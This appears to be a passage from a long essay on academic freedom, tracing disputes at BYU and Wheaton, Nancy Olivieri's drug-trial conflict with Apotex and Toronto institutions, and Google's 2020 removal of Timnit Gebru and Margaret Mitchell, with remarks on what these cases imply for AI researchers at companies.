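Two professors from other institutions visited BYU for the AAUP in January 1997 and talked to more than a hundred people. They concluded that the university's limits were too vague to warn anyone. BYU had given no guidance on when discussing a doctrine became contradicting it. The ban on "deliberately" attacking the church required reviewers to judge motives without a method for doing so. The examples rested on the test of serious harm, which could cover almost anything.

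BYU replied that the AAUP had approved a very similar rule at Gonzaga, a Jesuit university in Washington State. Gonzaga encouraged "intelligent analysis and discussion" of Catholic dogma but opposed "open espousal of viewpoints which contradict explicit principles" of the faith. The investigators answered that "espousal" plainly means advocacy, whereas BYU restricted "expression." They also said that explicit principles are easier to look up than "fundamental" ones. BYU accused the AAUP of changing its standard and said that all of the church's fundamental doctrines were explicit. It added that its accrediting agency had found the statement acceptable. BYU wrote that a religious university "cannot limit anything" if it could not stop a professor from publicly endorsing prayer to another God.

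BYU had the better argument on the narrow question of whether Houston had been warned. In 1993 her dean, Randall Jones, wrote that he found it a problem when "someone openly advocates praying to a Mother in Heaven," and she received a copy. She gave the talk a year later. The investigators said her remarks described a personal vision and were not advocacy, but that is hard to reconcile with her objection to the church's position in the same speech. In her favor, Jones later recommended her for tenure, so he clearly didn't think she had done the university serious harm.

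The investigators are much more persuasive about everyone else. Farr could not obtain the rule she had supposedly broken. The sociologist Lawrence Young had written in a book on contemporary Mormonism that the church's authority was "hegemonic." He said an administrator told him that this might be factually correct but put the church in a negative light. Young did get tenure, after a four-month examination of his file. Administrators also questioned the soundness of an article, later published in a social work journal, on Mormon women who had asked church leaders for help after childhood sexual abuse. The provost had the English department offer one candidate a job on condition that she never again write anything like an essay she had published on Anne Frank. She wouldn't promise, and didn't get the job. BYU responded that some of her writing was sexually inappropriate and that the university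 owed no academic freedom to people it hadn't hired.

These cases cover much more than prayer, and several concern the accuracy or publication of research. The investigators called BYU, the American university best placed to study Mormonism, "a dangerous place in which to be a scholar of Mormonism." Some of their evidence is thin because they relied partly on witnesses who would not be named, and BYU complained about this with some justification. The AAUP's annual meeting censured the administration in 1998. In *BYU in the Memory of the AAUP* (2008), Cary Nelson, then the association's president, wrote that it had never persuaded BYU to reverse its decision on Houston.

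### Who judges loyalty at BYU

Bishops also have a say in who works at BYU. A Latter-day Saint bishop is an unpaid layman who leads a local congregation, usually part-time. In 1996 BYU began asking bishops each year whether its Latter-day Saint employees were eligible for a temple recommend, the certificate that admits a member to the church's temples. Steven Epperson, a historian, lost his post after his bishop declined to certify him. Epperson had been missing Sunday school to help feed homeless people with his family, and he had put off tithing while his wife started a music school. Nobody at BYU had complained about his academic work, and he had no way to appeal the bishop's judgment. BYU told the AAUP that it makes its own decision after hearing from the bishop, but in this case it simply accepted the bishop's judgment.

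BYU has since put more of its limits in writing. In 2022 it began requiring new Latter-day Saint employees to hold a temple recommend. Deseret News' *BYU, other Latter-day Saint schools will require temple recommends for new hires* presented the rule as long-standing practice put in writing, and many people on campus reportedly wondered whether it had been the rule all along. BYU's *Ecclesiastical Conditions of Employment and University Standards Procedures* (2023), approved that December and revised in March 2025, applies to every applicant and every nonstudent employee. BYU keeps the right to "interpret, revise, or withdraw" such policies at any time and "at its sole discretion." Written notice therefore gives professors little protection, because they have no assurance that the limit they read when they sign will still be the same at their tenure review.

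Professors seem to have drawn that conclusion. For The Salt Lake Tribune's *BYU blue* (2025), reporters interviewed dozens of current and former faculty and administrators, and no current professor would speak on the record, not even those with continuing status. This is a chilling effect, in which people who have not been punished censor themselves because they have seen others punished or cannot tell what the limits are. Axios' *Religious loyalty vs. academic freedom* (2025) reported that some professors were leaving over the increasingly strict loyalty evaluations. Clark Gilbert, the church's education commissioner, had warned an audience of influential Latter-day Saints that the leadership "will not stand for a contrary opinion." A week earlier, the church-owned Deseret News had published the claim that faith-based schools offer more intellectual freedom than anywhere else.

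That claim isn't absurd. In The Aquila Report's *An Academic Farce*, a literature scholar who taught at Wheaton for 29 years says academic freedom was the reason for staying. The scholar thought most secular universities would have discouraged a book on the theology of reading. A professor whose beliefs fit the institution may well be freer there, but problems arise when the professor's beliefs or findings change.

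### Wheaton's creed

Wheaton is a nondenominational evangelical Protestant college. Its statement of faith dates from 1924, and its trustees, faculty and staff reaffirm it every year, according to *When Academic Freedom Collides with Religious Liberty of Religious Universities* (Bean and Wilson, 2019). The statement covers the nature of God, the creation, scripture, the place of Jesus Christ and the afterlife.

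A creed like this gives new professors better warning than a test of harm does, because it is short and public and they agree to it before they start. It also covers only certain subjects. An awkward finding about the college's finances or its graduates' careers may annoy the president, but it doesn't contradict a doctrine such as the Trinity. Under BYU's test, the same finding could count as a threat to the mission. However, a creed can't settle questions that its writers didn't anticipate.

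Joshua Hochschild, an untenured philosophy professor at Wheaton who taught Thomas Aquinas, became a Catholic in 2004. He believed he could still honestly sign Wheaton's statement of faith, but the president, Duane Litfin, disagreed. The statement gives the Bible "supreme and final authority," and Litfin held that Catholics, who also recognize the teaching authority of their church, could not accept those words in the sense Wheaton intended. The statement did not exclude Catholics by name, but Litfin's reading prevailed because he was the president, and Wheaton let Hochschild go.

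### "The same God"

Larycia Hawkins was a tenured political scientist at Wheaton. In December 2015 she announced on Facebook that she would wear a hijab, a Muslim headscarf, during Advent, the weeks before Christmas. She wrote that she stood in solidarity with Muslims because they, like her, were "people of the book," and that "we worship the same God." The college suspended her while it considered whether the post violated the statement of faith. She answered its questions in writing but then declined to discuss her theology further. In January the provost, Stanton Jones, recommended ending her tenure and employment. She told reporters she was "flummoxed and flabbergasted," according to Christianity Today's *Wheaton College Recommends Terminating Tenured Professor over 'Same God' Comments* (2016).

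Wheaton's statement of faith describes God as a Trinity of Father, Son and Holy Spirit, which Muslims reject. Some Christian theologians have argued that Muslims therefore worship a different being, and others that they worship the same being but are wrong about its nature. The statement doesn't settle the question, because it sets out what Wheaton's faculty must believe about God, not whom other people worship. Administrators reasonably worried that readers would take Hawkins's post to mean that all faiths are equal paths to God, though she hadn't written that.

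Faculty leaders unanimously asked the college to drop the case against Hawkins, and 78 of its roughly 200 professors publicly vouched for the orthodoxy of her theology, as Christianity Today reported. On February 6, 2016, Jones told the faculty that he had withdrawn his recommendation. He also apologized to Hawkins, in particular for putting her on leave too hastily. Hours later, she and the college announced that they would "part ways" under a confidential agreement.

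A hearing on whether Hawkins could stay had been five days away, Ax reported for Reuters in *Professor To 'Part Ways' With College Over Comments About Islam*. It would have been the first chance for anyone other than an administrator to rule on what the creed required, but the settlement prevented that. The next Wheaton professor who wants to write about Islam has only Hawkins's case as a guide. The president, Philip Ryken, announced a trustees' review of academic freedom, due process and possible racial and gender discrimination in the case, according to The Christian Century. In October the trustees published a 15-page report on what had gone wrong, which contained nine recommendations and eight prayers, according to Christianity Today.

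The AAUP took a milder line on Wheaton than it had on BYU. Bean and Wilson quote a comment on the AAUP's website that it would prefer colleges not to impose such restrictions, "but we have historically recognized the right of religious institutions to do so." The difference makes some sense given how the two colleges wrote their rules, but it doesn't reflect what happened to the professors. Hawkins lost her job despite having tenure and the support of much of the faculty.

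The important difference in practice was whether professors could dispute the school's reading of its doctrine. At BYU the trustees who applied the rule also led the church whose doctrine it protected, and Latter-day Saints believe that those leaders can receive new doctrine by revelation. A professor could hardly win an argument with them about what the church teaches. Wheaton has no such hierarchy above it. Its provost had no better claim to read the creed correctly than its theologians did, so the 78 signatures were evidence about the creed's meaning as well as a protest. The AAUP's founders had asked in 1915 that colleges with a creed name its interpreter in advance. BYU did so, but this didn't make its professors any safer. It might have helped at Wheaton, especially if the interpreter had been a faculty committee.

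### McConnell's defense of religious limits

In *Academic Freedom in Religious Colleges and Universities*, the legal scholar McConnell (1990) makes the fullest argument for letting religious universities set such limits. BYU's drafters quoted it at length. McConnell starts from the two kinds of freedom that BYU later adopted, individual and institutional, and notes that the AAUP has mostly defended the first while the Supreme Court has put more weight on the second. In 1957 Justice Felix Frankfurter listed four freedoms of a university: to decide who may teach, what they teach, how they teach it, and whom to admit. McConnell thinks institutional freedom should come first at religious universities.

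McConnell has three main reasons. First, if every university must ignore religion when it hires, each faculty becomes more mixed, but the faculties come to resemble one another, and the country loses places where people work from different premises. Second, he argues that academic freedom grew out of opposition to dogma and so must not become a dogma itself. The principle rests on the assumption that knowledge advances through individual reason and criticism. Some religious traditions hold that reason also needs authority, community and faith, and McConnell would let them test that idea. Third, small religions need colleges to pass on their teachings, and some might not survive without them.

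McConnell limits his argument in ways that his admirers tend to leave out. He thinks religious colleges should be free to decide whether to restrict their professors, without pressure from the government or the organized profession, but he does not urge them to do it. He makes the case specifically for modern America, where academia is overwhelmingly secular and there are enough institutions for real diversity. He writes that his assessment would likely be different where there are few institutions.

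The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson and the law professor Matthew Finkin published a reply in 1993. Both had worked with the AAUP on these questions, and Finkin had sat on the 1988 subcommittee that took a hard line on the limitations clause. He had already made one central objection in 1983, when he argued that society may choose to tolerate a college where nobody can contradict an official truth, but that "the freedom to be an unfree place" is not academic freedom, and calling it that debases the term. On this view, a church has the right to run BYU as it likes, but it can't call its power over professors academic freedom, because the term was coined to protect them from such power.

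The BYU cases support Finkin's point about the wording. The administration invoked institutional freedom to justify refusing Houston tenure, although her own department had judged her work sound and no outside body was trying to control BYU.

McConnell's stronger point is about honesty. Finkin's subcommittee wrote that colleges using the limitations clause give up "the moral right to proclaim themselves as authentic seats of higher learning." A college would then lose its standing if it disclosed its limits and risk censure if it hid them. Douglas Laycock, another law professor, warned that this gives colleges a powerful reason to disclose nothing. The AAUP committee above the subcommittee declined to adopt that part of the report, partly because it did not think the association should decide which institutions are authentic.

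The argument from variety depends on professors being able to leave. Houston found a post in New Mexico, but BYU's retirement plan did not transfer, which made leaving costly for older colleagues. McConnell's condition also makes his argument hard to extend to AI companies. Only a few build the most capable models, and a researcher who leaves one loses access to the systems they were studying.

Bean and Wilson, who are sympathetic to religious universities, propose giving the university the last word on theology, such as the nature of God, and giving professors full academic freedom on claims that evidence could prove false. They think BYU's treatment of Houston is defensible if the university confined itself to matters of deep theological importance. The AAUP's report gives good reason to doubt that it did. Their proposal would let BYU forbid Houston's talk and let Wheaton rule on Hawkins's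 post, but it would protect Young's description of church authority to the extent that evidence could confirm it. It would also protect nearly everything an AI safety researcher is likely to find, because experiments can test whether a model deceives its users.

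## A Toronto hospital and Nancy Olivieri: a drug risk and a confidentiality contract

Bean and Wilson would give professors full freedom on claims that evidence could prove false. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and a professor at the University of Toronto, made such a claim in 1996. She had concluded that an experimental drug was failing many of her patients. The finding contradicted no doctrine of the hospital or the university, and a children's hospital would presumably want its patients warned. Her opponent was Apotex, the drug company that sponsored the research, and it relied on a contract she had signed.

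### The drug and the contract

Olivieri's patients had thalassemia major, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little working hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Untreated, it kills in early childhood. Regular transfusions keep patients alive but load the body with iron, which slowly damages the heart, liver and glands. The standard drug, deferoxamine, removes the iron, and some patients had lived for more than thirty years on it. But a pump has to infuse it under the skin for many hours, typically five nights a week, and patients often skip it, especially teenagers. The mother of a 14-year-old patient said in the Maclean's article *Drug Trials Controversy* (1998) that her daughter had "known pain from Day 1" because of the injections.

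Deferiprone, then usually called L1, came as a tablet. According to *Deferiprone and Iron–Maltol*, a history favorable to the drug, major drug companies showed little interest in it, largely because rich countries have few thalassemia patients. Olivieri began a pilot study in 1989 with public money and a supply that a university chemist made. When she needed a larger trial, her collaborator Gideon Koren approached Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic drugs. His contact was Michael Spino, an old colleague who had become an Apotex executive and was still a professor at the university.

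Apotex sponsored two trials in Toronto. One randomly assigned patients to deferiprone or deferoxamine. The other continued the pilot study, whose patients had not kept up with the nightly infusions, to see how deferiprone performed over several years. Olivieri and Koren signed the contract for the randomized trial in April 1993. Its confidentiality clause appears in *The Olivieri Report* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2001), from an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), which represents faculty unions. The clause required everything learned in the trial to be kept "secret and confidential" during the contract and for a year afterward, except from regulators deciding whether to license the drug. The investigators could not publish anything without the company's written approval.

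The hospital's research ethics board, which had to clear studies on patients, approved the trial protocol without seeing or asking for the contract. The protocol encouraged the investigators to publish, and it let Apotex review their manuscripts but not block them. Olivieri later called signing the contract a "very, very naïve mistake," but a review of it probably wouldn't have protected her, because the university's own policy allowed a sponsor to hold back results for twelve months after a project ended.

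The contract for the long-term trial, signed in October 1995, had no confidentiality clause. Both risks that Olivieri later reported came from that trial's data. Apotex therefore had no contractual basis for its subsequent threats over those data, but nobody seems to have noticed this at the time.

### What the liver readings showed

Doctors measure a patient's iron most accurately in the liver, usually by taking a small tissue sample with a needle. Patients in the Toronto trials had this test about once a year. Olivieri had published encouraging results in April 1995, based on data up to mid-1994, but the readings since then were worse. By early 1996 she was worried about 12 of the 19 patients in her analysis. Iron was rising in three, had settled in three more at a level linked to early death, and had settled above the desirable range in six. The other seven were doing well. Gary Brittenham,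 an authority on iron disorders who worked with her on the analysis, agreed that patients faced a new risk.

Spino thought the same numbers were good news. About three-quarters of the patients were responding adequately, in his view, which he called "certainly meritorious" in people who would not take the standard drug. He had a point, since a partly effective tablet may do more good than an infusion the patient skips. Kontoghiorghes, a researcher at a London hospital, had argued in a 1991 letter to the BMJ that deferiprone's possible life-saving benefit might outweigh the risk of toxicity for patients whom deferoxamine was not treating adequately. *Efficacy and possible adverse effects* (al-Refaie, Wonke and colleagues, 1992) reported a British trial which confirmed that the drug removed iron. But in December 1996 Wonke's group reported from a longer study that deferiprone alone kept iron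 at a safe level in "only a minority" of patients. Olivieri had used nearly the same words in a draft letter to her own patients seven months earlier.

Thompson and colleagues argued that Olivieri had to warn patients whether or not her finding proved correct. People in a trial consent on the basis of what the investigators know, so once an investigator has reasonable grounds to suspect a new risk, participants are entitled to hear about it and decide whether to stay. Spino answered that a false warning would misinform them. That is a fair worry in principle, but settling it was the ethics board's job, and Olivieri had offered to send the board Apotex's letters along with her own report.

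Apotex at first agreed that the board should see the data. Two days later Spino called Olivieri's report "premature" and said it "may trigger an unwarranted decision." She sent it anyway. In April the board's chair, Stanley Zlotkin, directed her to rewrite the consent forms and to inform the regulator and the patients' other doctors. When Spino objected, Zlotkin replied, "My mandate is to protect study subjects and patients."

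### Legal warnings and the loss of a post

Olivieri submitted the new forms on May 20, 1996. Four days later Apotex ended both trials and recalled its drug from the hospital pharmacy. Spino warned her by voicemail that she would face legal action if she told patients the drug was working in only a minority of them. In June he told Brittenham that Apotex could not keep a lead investigator who didn't believe in the drug. But trials are run to find out whether a drug works, and Olivieri had asked to continue the research. Apotex's own expert panel urged the company to restart the trials, but it refused.

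The university's dean of medicine, Arnold Aberman, then arranged for patients who seemed to be benefiting from deferiprone to keep getting it under a government emergency program, provided they accepted the newly identified risk. In February 1997 Olivieri and a liver pathologist reviewed old patient records and found signs that the drug itself might speed up liver fibrosis (scarring). Despite further legal warnings, she informed her patients, Apotex and Health Canada, the federal health department. She also moved the patients back to deferoxamine.

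The warnings led her, on legal advice, to withdraw a paper from a conference in Malta that April. She put it back on the program after learning that an Apotex employee would present two papers there. Those papers, with Koren as senior author, used data from the same trials and called the drug effective and safe. Koren had been assuring her that he agreed with her about the first risk. The New England Journal of Medicine published her results in August 1998. According to Relias Media's *Oral Iron Chelation Therapy*, a summary for doctors, the study covered 18 patients and found that deferiprone had not controlled their iron and may have worsened fibrosis.

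A professorship was little help against this pressure, because tenure doesn't pay for a legal defense when an outside company threatens to sue. CAUT's *Investigator's Disclosure Fuels Ethics Debate* reported that the hospital refused Olivieri legal help because she had not obtained its approval for the contract. Her lawyers came from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defense organization for doctors. Their job was to limit her liability, so they sometimes advised her to keep quiet when other doctors prescribing the drug needed to hear from her.

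On January 6, 1999, the hospital removed Olivieri as director of its program for inherited blood disorders without letting her answer the charges against her. Besides the drug dispute, she had fought the administration since the mid-1990s over resources and a plan to move sickle cell patients to regional hospitals, and that conflict came to a head at the same time. But on the day it removed her, the hospital also ordered her and three colleagues who had supported her not to discuss their concerns in public, and it told her supporters that their conduct over Apotex had been unacceptable. Those orders are hard to explain as part of a dispute over sickle cell care. After protests from scientists abroad and from faculty groups, the university's president, Robert Prichard, brokered a settlement within three weeks. It restored her authority over research and patient care in the program and committed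 the hospital to support her financially if Apotex took legal action.

### The donation

The university had been discussing a large gift from Apotex since 1991. In spring 1998 the university and the company agreed in principle on C$20 million for the university and C$10 million for its teaching hospitals, which would have been the university's largest donation ever. It was meant to help pay for a biomedical research center costing about C$92 million. That autumn, after newspapers took up Olivieri's case, the two sides suspended talks until the dispute was over and Apotex was "cleared of wrongdoing," so the university now stood to gain if an inquiry went against its own professor.

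Talks resumed in 1999. At Apotex's request, Prichard wrote to Canada's prime minister to oppose changes to drug patent rules that would have cost the company money, arguing that the changes could endanger the new building. He later apologized to the university for the letter. The government went ahead with the changes, and Apotex withdrew from the agreement. In 2000 the university listed a smaller gift from the company, of between C$5 million and C$10 million.

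None of this proves that officials abandoned Olivieri for the money. They acknowledged that Apotex was behaving improperly, and Aberman asked it to stop, but they did little else until 1999. CAUT's inquiry concluded that administrators negotiating a major gift may find it hard to stay objective when the donor is in a dispute with a researcher. Prichard's letter at least shows that the prospect of the gift could lead a university president to act on the company's behalf.

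### The inquiries

The hospital commissioned the first review from Arnold Naimark, a former president of the University of Manitoba. His December 1998 report found that Olivieri had been too slow to tell the ethics board about the possible liver damage. It cited a letter in which she said the only reason the board had not been told sooner was that her lawyer wanted Apotex informed first. Olivieri and her main supporters had refused to take part in the review, partly because Apotex had donated to the university during Naimark's presidency. Naimark went ahead without contacting her research collaborators.

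Naimark's criticism depends on whether Olivieri's patients were still in a trial in early 1997. He thought that Apotex had withdrawn only its sponsorship and that the research had continued, so Olivieri had to tell the research ethics board. CAUT's inquiry, published in October 2001, concluded that the trials had ended in May 1996. On that view, the patients were receiving treatment under the emergency program, and Olivieri's duty was to inform them, Apotex and Health Canada, as she had done.

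The documents strongly support the second reading. Apotex had told Health Canada that it had terminated both trials, and the board had stamped notices of termination as received in August 1996. Naimark and his two associates later said they had not known of the 1995 contract, which let Apotex end the long-term trial at any time.

CAUT had taken Olivieri's side before it set up its inquiry, and the hospital, the university and Apotex declined to participate. The inquiry's three investigators worked unpaid, hired their own lawyer and made CAUT promise to publish whatever they wrote. Even so, the university's administration regarded their report as the complainants' version of events.

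Much of the testimony against Olivieri came from Koren. During the Naimark review he had begun sending anonymous letters that disparaged her and her supporters, and he denied it for months until DNA evidence identified him. In April 2000 the hospital and the university disciplined him for gross misconduct but did not dismiss him. Two weeks later the hospital publicly referred accusations against Olivieri to the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which licenses the province's doctors. The accusations came mainly from Koren and the hospital's chief of pediatrics, Hugh O'Brodovich. The hospital questioned whether she had kept patients on deferiprone after suspecting it of harming them, had ordered liver biopsies for research, and had failed to tell her superiors about the danger.

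The College's finding carries the most weight because neither side had appointed it and it consulted outside specialists. In *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, Thompson, Baird and Downie (2002) quote its decision of December 19, 2001, that no action against Olivieri was warranted. The College found that she had informed patients promptly and moved them off the drug in good time, and it called her advice on biopsies "not only reasonable, but commendable in the circumstances." The university dropped its parallel case in January 2002. The College was judging her conduct as a doctor, so its decision did not establish that deferiprone scars the liver.

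### The drug's later record

European regulators gave Apotex a restricted license for deferiprone in 1999, and Olivieri challenged the license in court. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2011 for thalassemia patients whose existing treatment was not removing enough iron, and Canada followed in 2015. Later trials found that it clears iron from the heart well, and heart disease is the most common cause of death from iron overload. Doctors now use it widely, sometimes with deferoxamine. The scientific case for the drug was therefore better than a reader of the 1998 paper might have guessed, though its approval as a second choice fits Olivieri's finding that it fails many patients when used alone.

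Apotex's decision in 1996 also made the question harder to answer. Of the 66 patients in the randomized trial, 59 were in Toronto, and the seven left in Montreal were far too few for a comparison with deferoxamine. *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2019 paper that Olivieri coauthored, notes that US regulators licensed another tablet, deferasirox, in 2005 after randomized trials found it no worse than deferoxamine.

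### Contracts that cannot forbid a warning

Under the AAUP's limitations clause, a college strengthens its position by putting a restriction in writing before it hires a professor. Olivieri had signed a written restriction, but under the rules that came out of her case, some restrictions are unacceptable even when signed, because the people they endanger never agreed to them. A law professor who advised CAUT's inquiry thought the courts would agree. In his opinion, a doctor has a legal duty to disclose significant risks to patients, and a contract term is void to the extent that it prohibits this.

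In March 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals announced that they would no longer accept clauses that could stop a clinical investigator from disclosing risks. Sponsors could not suppress results, but they could normally delay publication for up to six months, or up to twelve in exceptional cases. The institutions later ruled out binding arbitration over patient safety because an arbitrator might order a doctor to hide a side effect. They also checked 152 agreements signed between April and October 2001. None allowed a sponsor to suppress results indefinitely, but only 82 percent explicitly protected the right to disclose safety concerns. Only two sponsors had refused to sign because of the new terms.

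A university that sets strict terms on its own can lose sponsors to less strict universities. In September 2001 the editors of about a dozen medical journals, including The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, tried to set a common standard through the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Their statement, posted on the committee's website as *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2007), says they will not publish studies in which the sponsor has sole control of the data or can withhold publication. A sponsor may review a manuscript for a limited time, for example 30 to 60 days, to protect its patents. The editors also wanted researchers to have access to the raw data and a real say in a trial's design, and many planned to ask the responsible author to sign a statement saying they had controlled the decision to publish.

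The editors had leverage because companies use papers in well-known journals to market their drugs. They had less leverage over a study that a company didn't want published, since the company would lose nothing if a journal refused it. ICMJE also noted that private research firms, which are cheaper and less troublesome for sponsors than universities, received 60 percent of the industry's research grants in the United States in 2000. Researchers at an AI company are in a similar position to the staff of those firms, with no university between them and the company that pays for their research.

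Researchers at Duke University surveyed 108 American medical institutions about agreements they had made with sponsors between November 2001 and January 2002. Relias Media's *Duke* reported that few of the agreements met the standard, which the editors had published only months before.

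## Google: the 2020 dispute over a language model paper and the review of sensitive research

Unlike Nancy Olivieri, who had a hospital and a university that could have sided with her, Timnit Gebru worked for the company that objected to her findings. She was a computer scientist at Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team of about a dozen people studying the ethics of artificial intelligence. She was known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. In November 2020 Google told her to withdraw a paper on language models, and about two weeks later she no longer worked there.

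### What the paper argued

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The best known in 2020 was OpenAI's GPT-3, and Google already used a model of its own in its search engine. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, reviewed existing research on such models and asked whether they were getting too big. It reported no new experiments. The lead author, Emily Bender, is a linguist at the University of Washington.

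"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned, among other things, about the environmental harm of large language models. It cited an estimate that one automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, when the average person accounts for about five tons a year. It also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in their language.

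They also argued that a bigger collection of text isn't necessarily more representative. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. About two-thirds of American Reddit users were men, and nearly as many were under thirty. A model trained on such text picks up its slurs and stereotypes. The collections had also grown so large that nobody could properly document what was in them.

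The title comes from their description of a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they combined in its training text, "without any reference to meaning," much as a parrot repeats sounds. People who read fluent text tend to assume that someone meant it, so a bad translation that reads well may go unnoticed, and extremists could use a model to produce convincing propaganda cheaply.

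Bender and her coauthors recommended weighing the environmental impact and financial cost before building a model, choosing and documenting the training text instead of "ingesting everything on the web," and putting more effort into research that did not depend on model size. Their comparison of language models to parrots is less convincing now, because later models solve problems that are hard to explain as stitching together remembered phrases. But Google's known objections were to the paper's claims about energy and bias and to its gloomy tone.

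### The order to withdraw

Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the drawbacks of language models. By her own account, she told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she and her coauthors wrote it, and she sent a draft to more than thirty researchers. The paper received internal approval, and the authors submitted it to a conference.

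Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, then called her to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several Google colleagues from it. Gebru had until November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. She asked who had objected and what she could change. Kacholia sent a list of the paper's supposed flaws to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, but told him to read it to Gebru without giving her a copy.

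He read the document to Gebru on Thanksgiving Day. According to her notes, it said that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. It proposed no specific edits. It also said that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. If that was true, it was worth publishing, and the authors could have added it to the paper with the evidence. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would either withdraw the paper or remove every connection to Google.

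On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after enough time to make sure her team could manage without her. The other email went to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the laboratory her team belonged to. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. In it, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference," accused Google of silencing marginalized people, and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on the company.

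Kacholia rejected the conditions the next evening and wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the email to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru learned of her departure when a member of her team messaged to ask whether she had resigned.

### Resignation or dismissal

Google has always said that Gebru resigned. Dean told staff that she had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that the company accepted "her decision to resign." Gebru said that Google had fired her, and on Twitter she said the reason was the email to the mailing list. Vice reported that Bengio, her manager, knew of no resignation.

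Gebru says Google fired her and Google says she resigned, but they hardly disagree about what happened. She offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her terms, and Google refused them and ended her employment immediately. "Fired" is more accurate, because she had not offered to leave that night. The difference probably had little legal effect for an at-will employee, but it would have mattered a great deal for a tenured professor, because a university would have had to prove at a hearing that her two emails were cause for dismissal.

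Gebru's email to the mailing list makes it harder to claim that Google dismissed her for her research. She was a manager, and she had told a large group of employees to give up on a company program, which many employers would discipline a manager for doing. But much of the email was about the order to withdraw the paper, so Google could hardly separate her conduct from the dispute that had provoked it.

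### How good the paper was

One of the two kinds of reasons Dean gave staff for blocking the paper was procedural. He wrote that Google required two weeks for review, but that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline and someone had approved it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Gebru said she had warned the policy staff two months earlier. Both accounts can be true, since she could have told the staff that a paper was coming before she gave it to them. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote on Twitter at the time that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held this paper to an unusual standard.

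Dean's other reason was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research." He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work that had made them much more efficient, and that it raised the problem of bias but not recent attempts to reduce it.

He had a point about energy. In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and other engineers, most of them at Google, published a paper that put the emissions from the model-design search at 3.2 tons, roughly a ninetieth of the estimate that Bender and her coauthors had cited. The researchers who made that estimate had not known how Google ran the search or on what hardware. Gebru's outside coauthors couldn't have known this in 2020 either, because Google had not yet published it. A reviewer who knew could have helped Gebru and her coauthors correct the number.

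Scholars normally add missing references to a paper rather than withdraw it, and Gebru had asked for a chance to revise. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and the authors were to present it there on March 10, 2021, according to a release reprinted by ENN, an environmental news site. Simonite reported that many AI researchers who read leaked copies during the dispute found it neither controversial nor especially original. The AAUP's founders would have left the paper's quality for scholars like these to judge. Dean was a distinguished computer scientist and far better qualified to judge the paper than a board of trustees would have been, but he also ran research for a company that was putting language models into its main product.

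Google got its name removed from the paper. Dean had counted five Google employees among its authors. In slides for a later talk, Bender listed seven authors, including Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, but the published paper lists only four. Gebru is listed under an outside affiliation, and the fourth author is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether." That affiliation is apparently a joke about the anonymous reviewers, since Gebru had titled her reply to Kacholia "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google."

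A company has a reason to care about its name on a paper that does not apply to a university. A lawyer or regulator might well quote a paper by five Google employees as an admission by Google, whereas readers don't usually take a professor's article for the university's official view. A printed disclaimer could have addressed much of that concern. Removing the employees' names instead left readers unaware that most of these critics of large language models had worked at a company that was building them.

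### Margaret Mitchell

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism at Google had contributed to Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources inside the company, she wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. The script set off an internal security system, and Google suspended her on January 20, 2021, then fired her on February 19. Google said it had found "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of "confidential, business-sensitive documents."

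Copying company files in bulk is a firing offense at many companies, and an employer cannot easily ignore it even when the employee had a sympathetic motive. Google may well have believed that it had no choice but to fire Mitchell. It also had an obvious interest in removing her, because she was the remaining leader of a team that was publicly accusing it of censorship. A hearing before peers could have examined what she copied, whether it was sensitive, and how Google had treated other employees who did the same thing. Google instead gave reporters a short statement that outsiders cannot check.

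### Google's publication review

Google researchers submitted every paper for internal review before sending it to a journal or conference. The standard review looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Reviewers could ask for changes or rule a paper unsuitable, and Dean told staff that both were common. He said that a "cross functional team" gave its view on Gebru's paper, and that he and Kacholia made the decision.

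In 2020 Google added another stage of review for research on sensitive topics. Reuters reported this in December, in a story that Insurance Journal published as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google instructed researchers, on internal web pages, to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on any of dozens of topics, including bias in Google's own services, content recommendation systems, face analysis, self-driving vehicles, location data, the oil industry, religion, China and Israel. Three employees said the policy began in June. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

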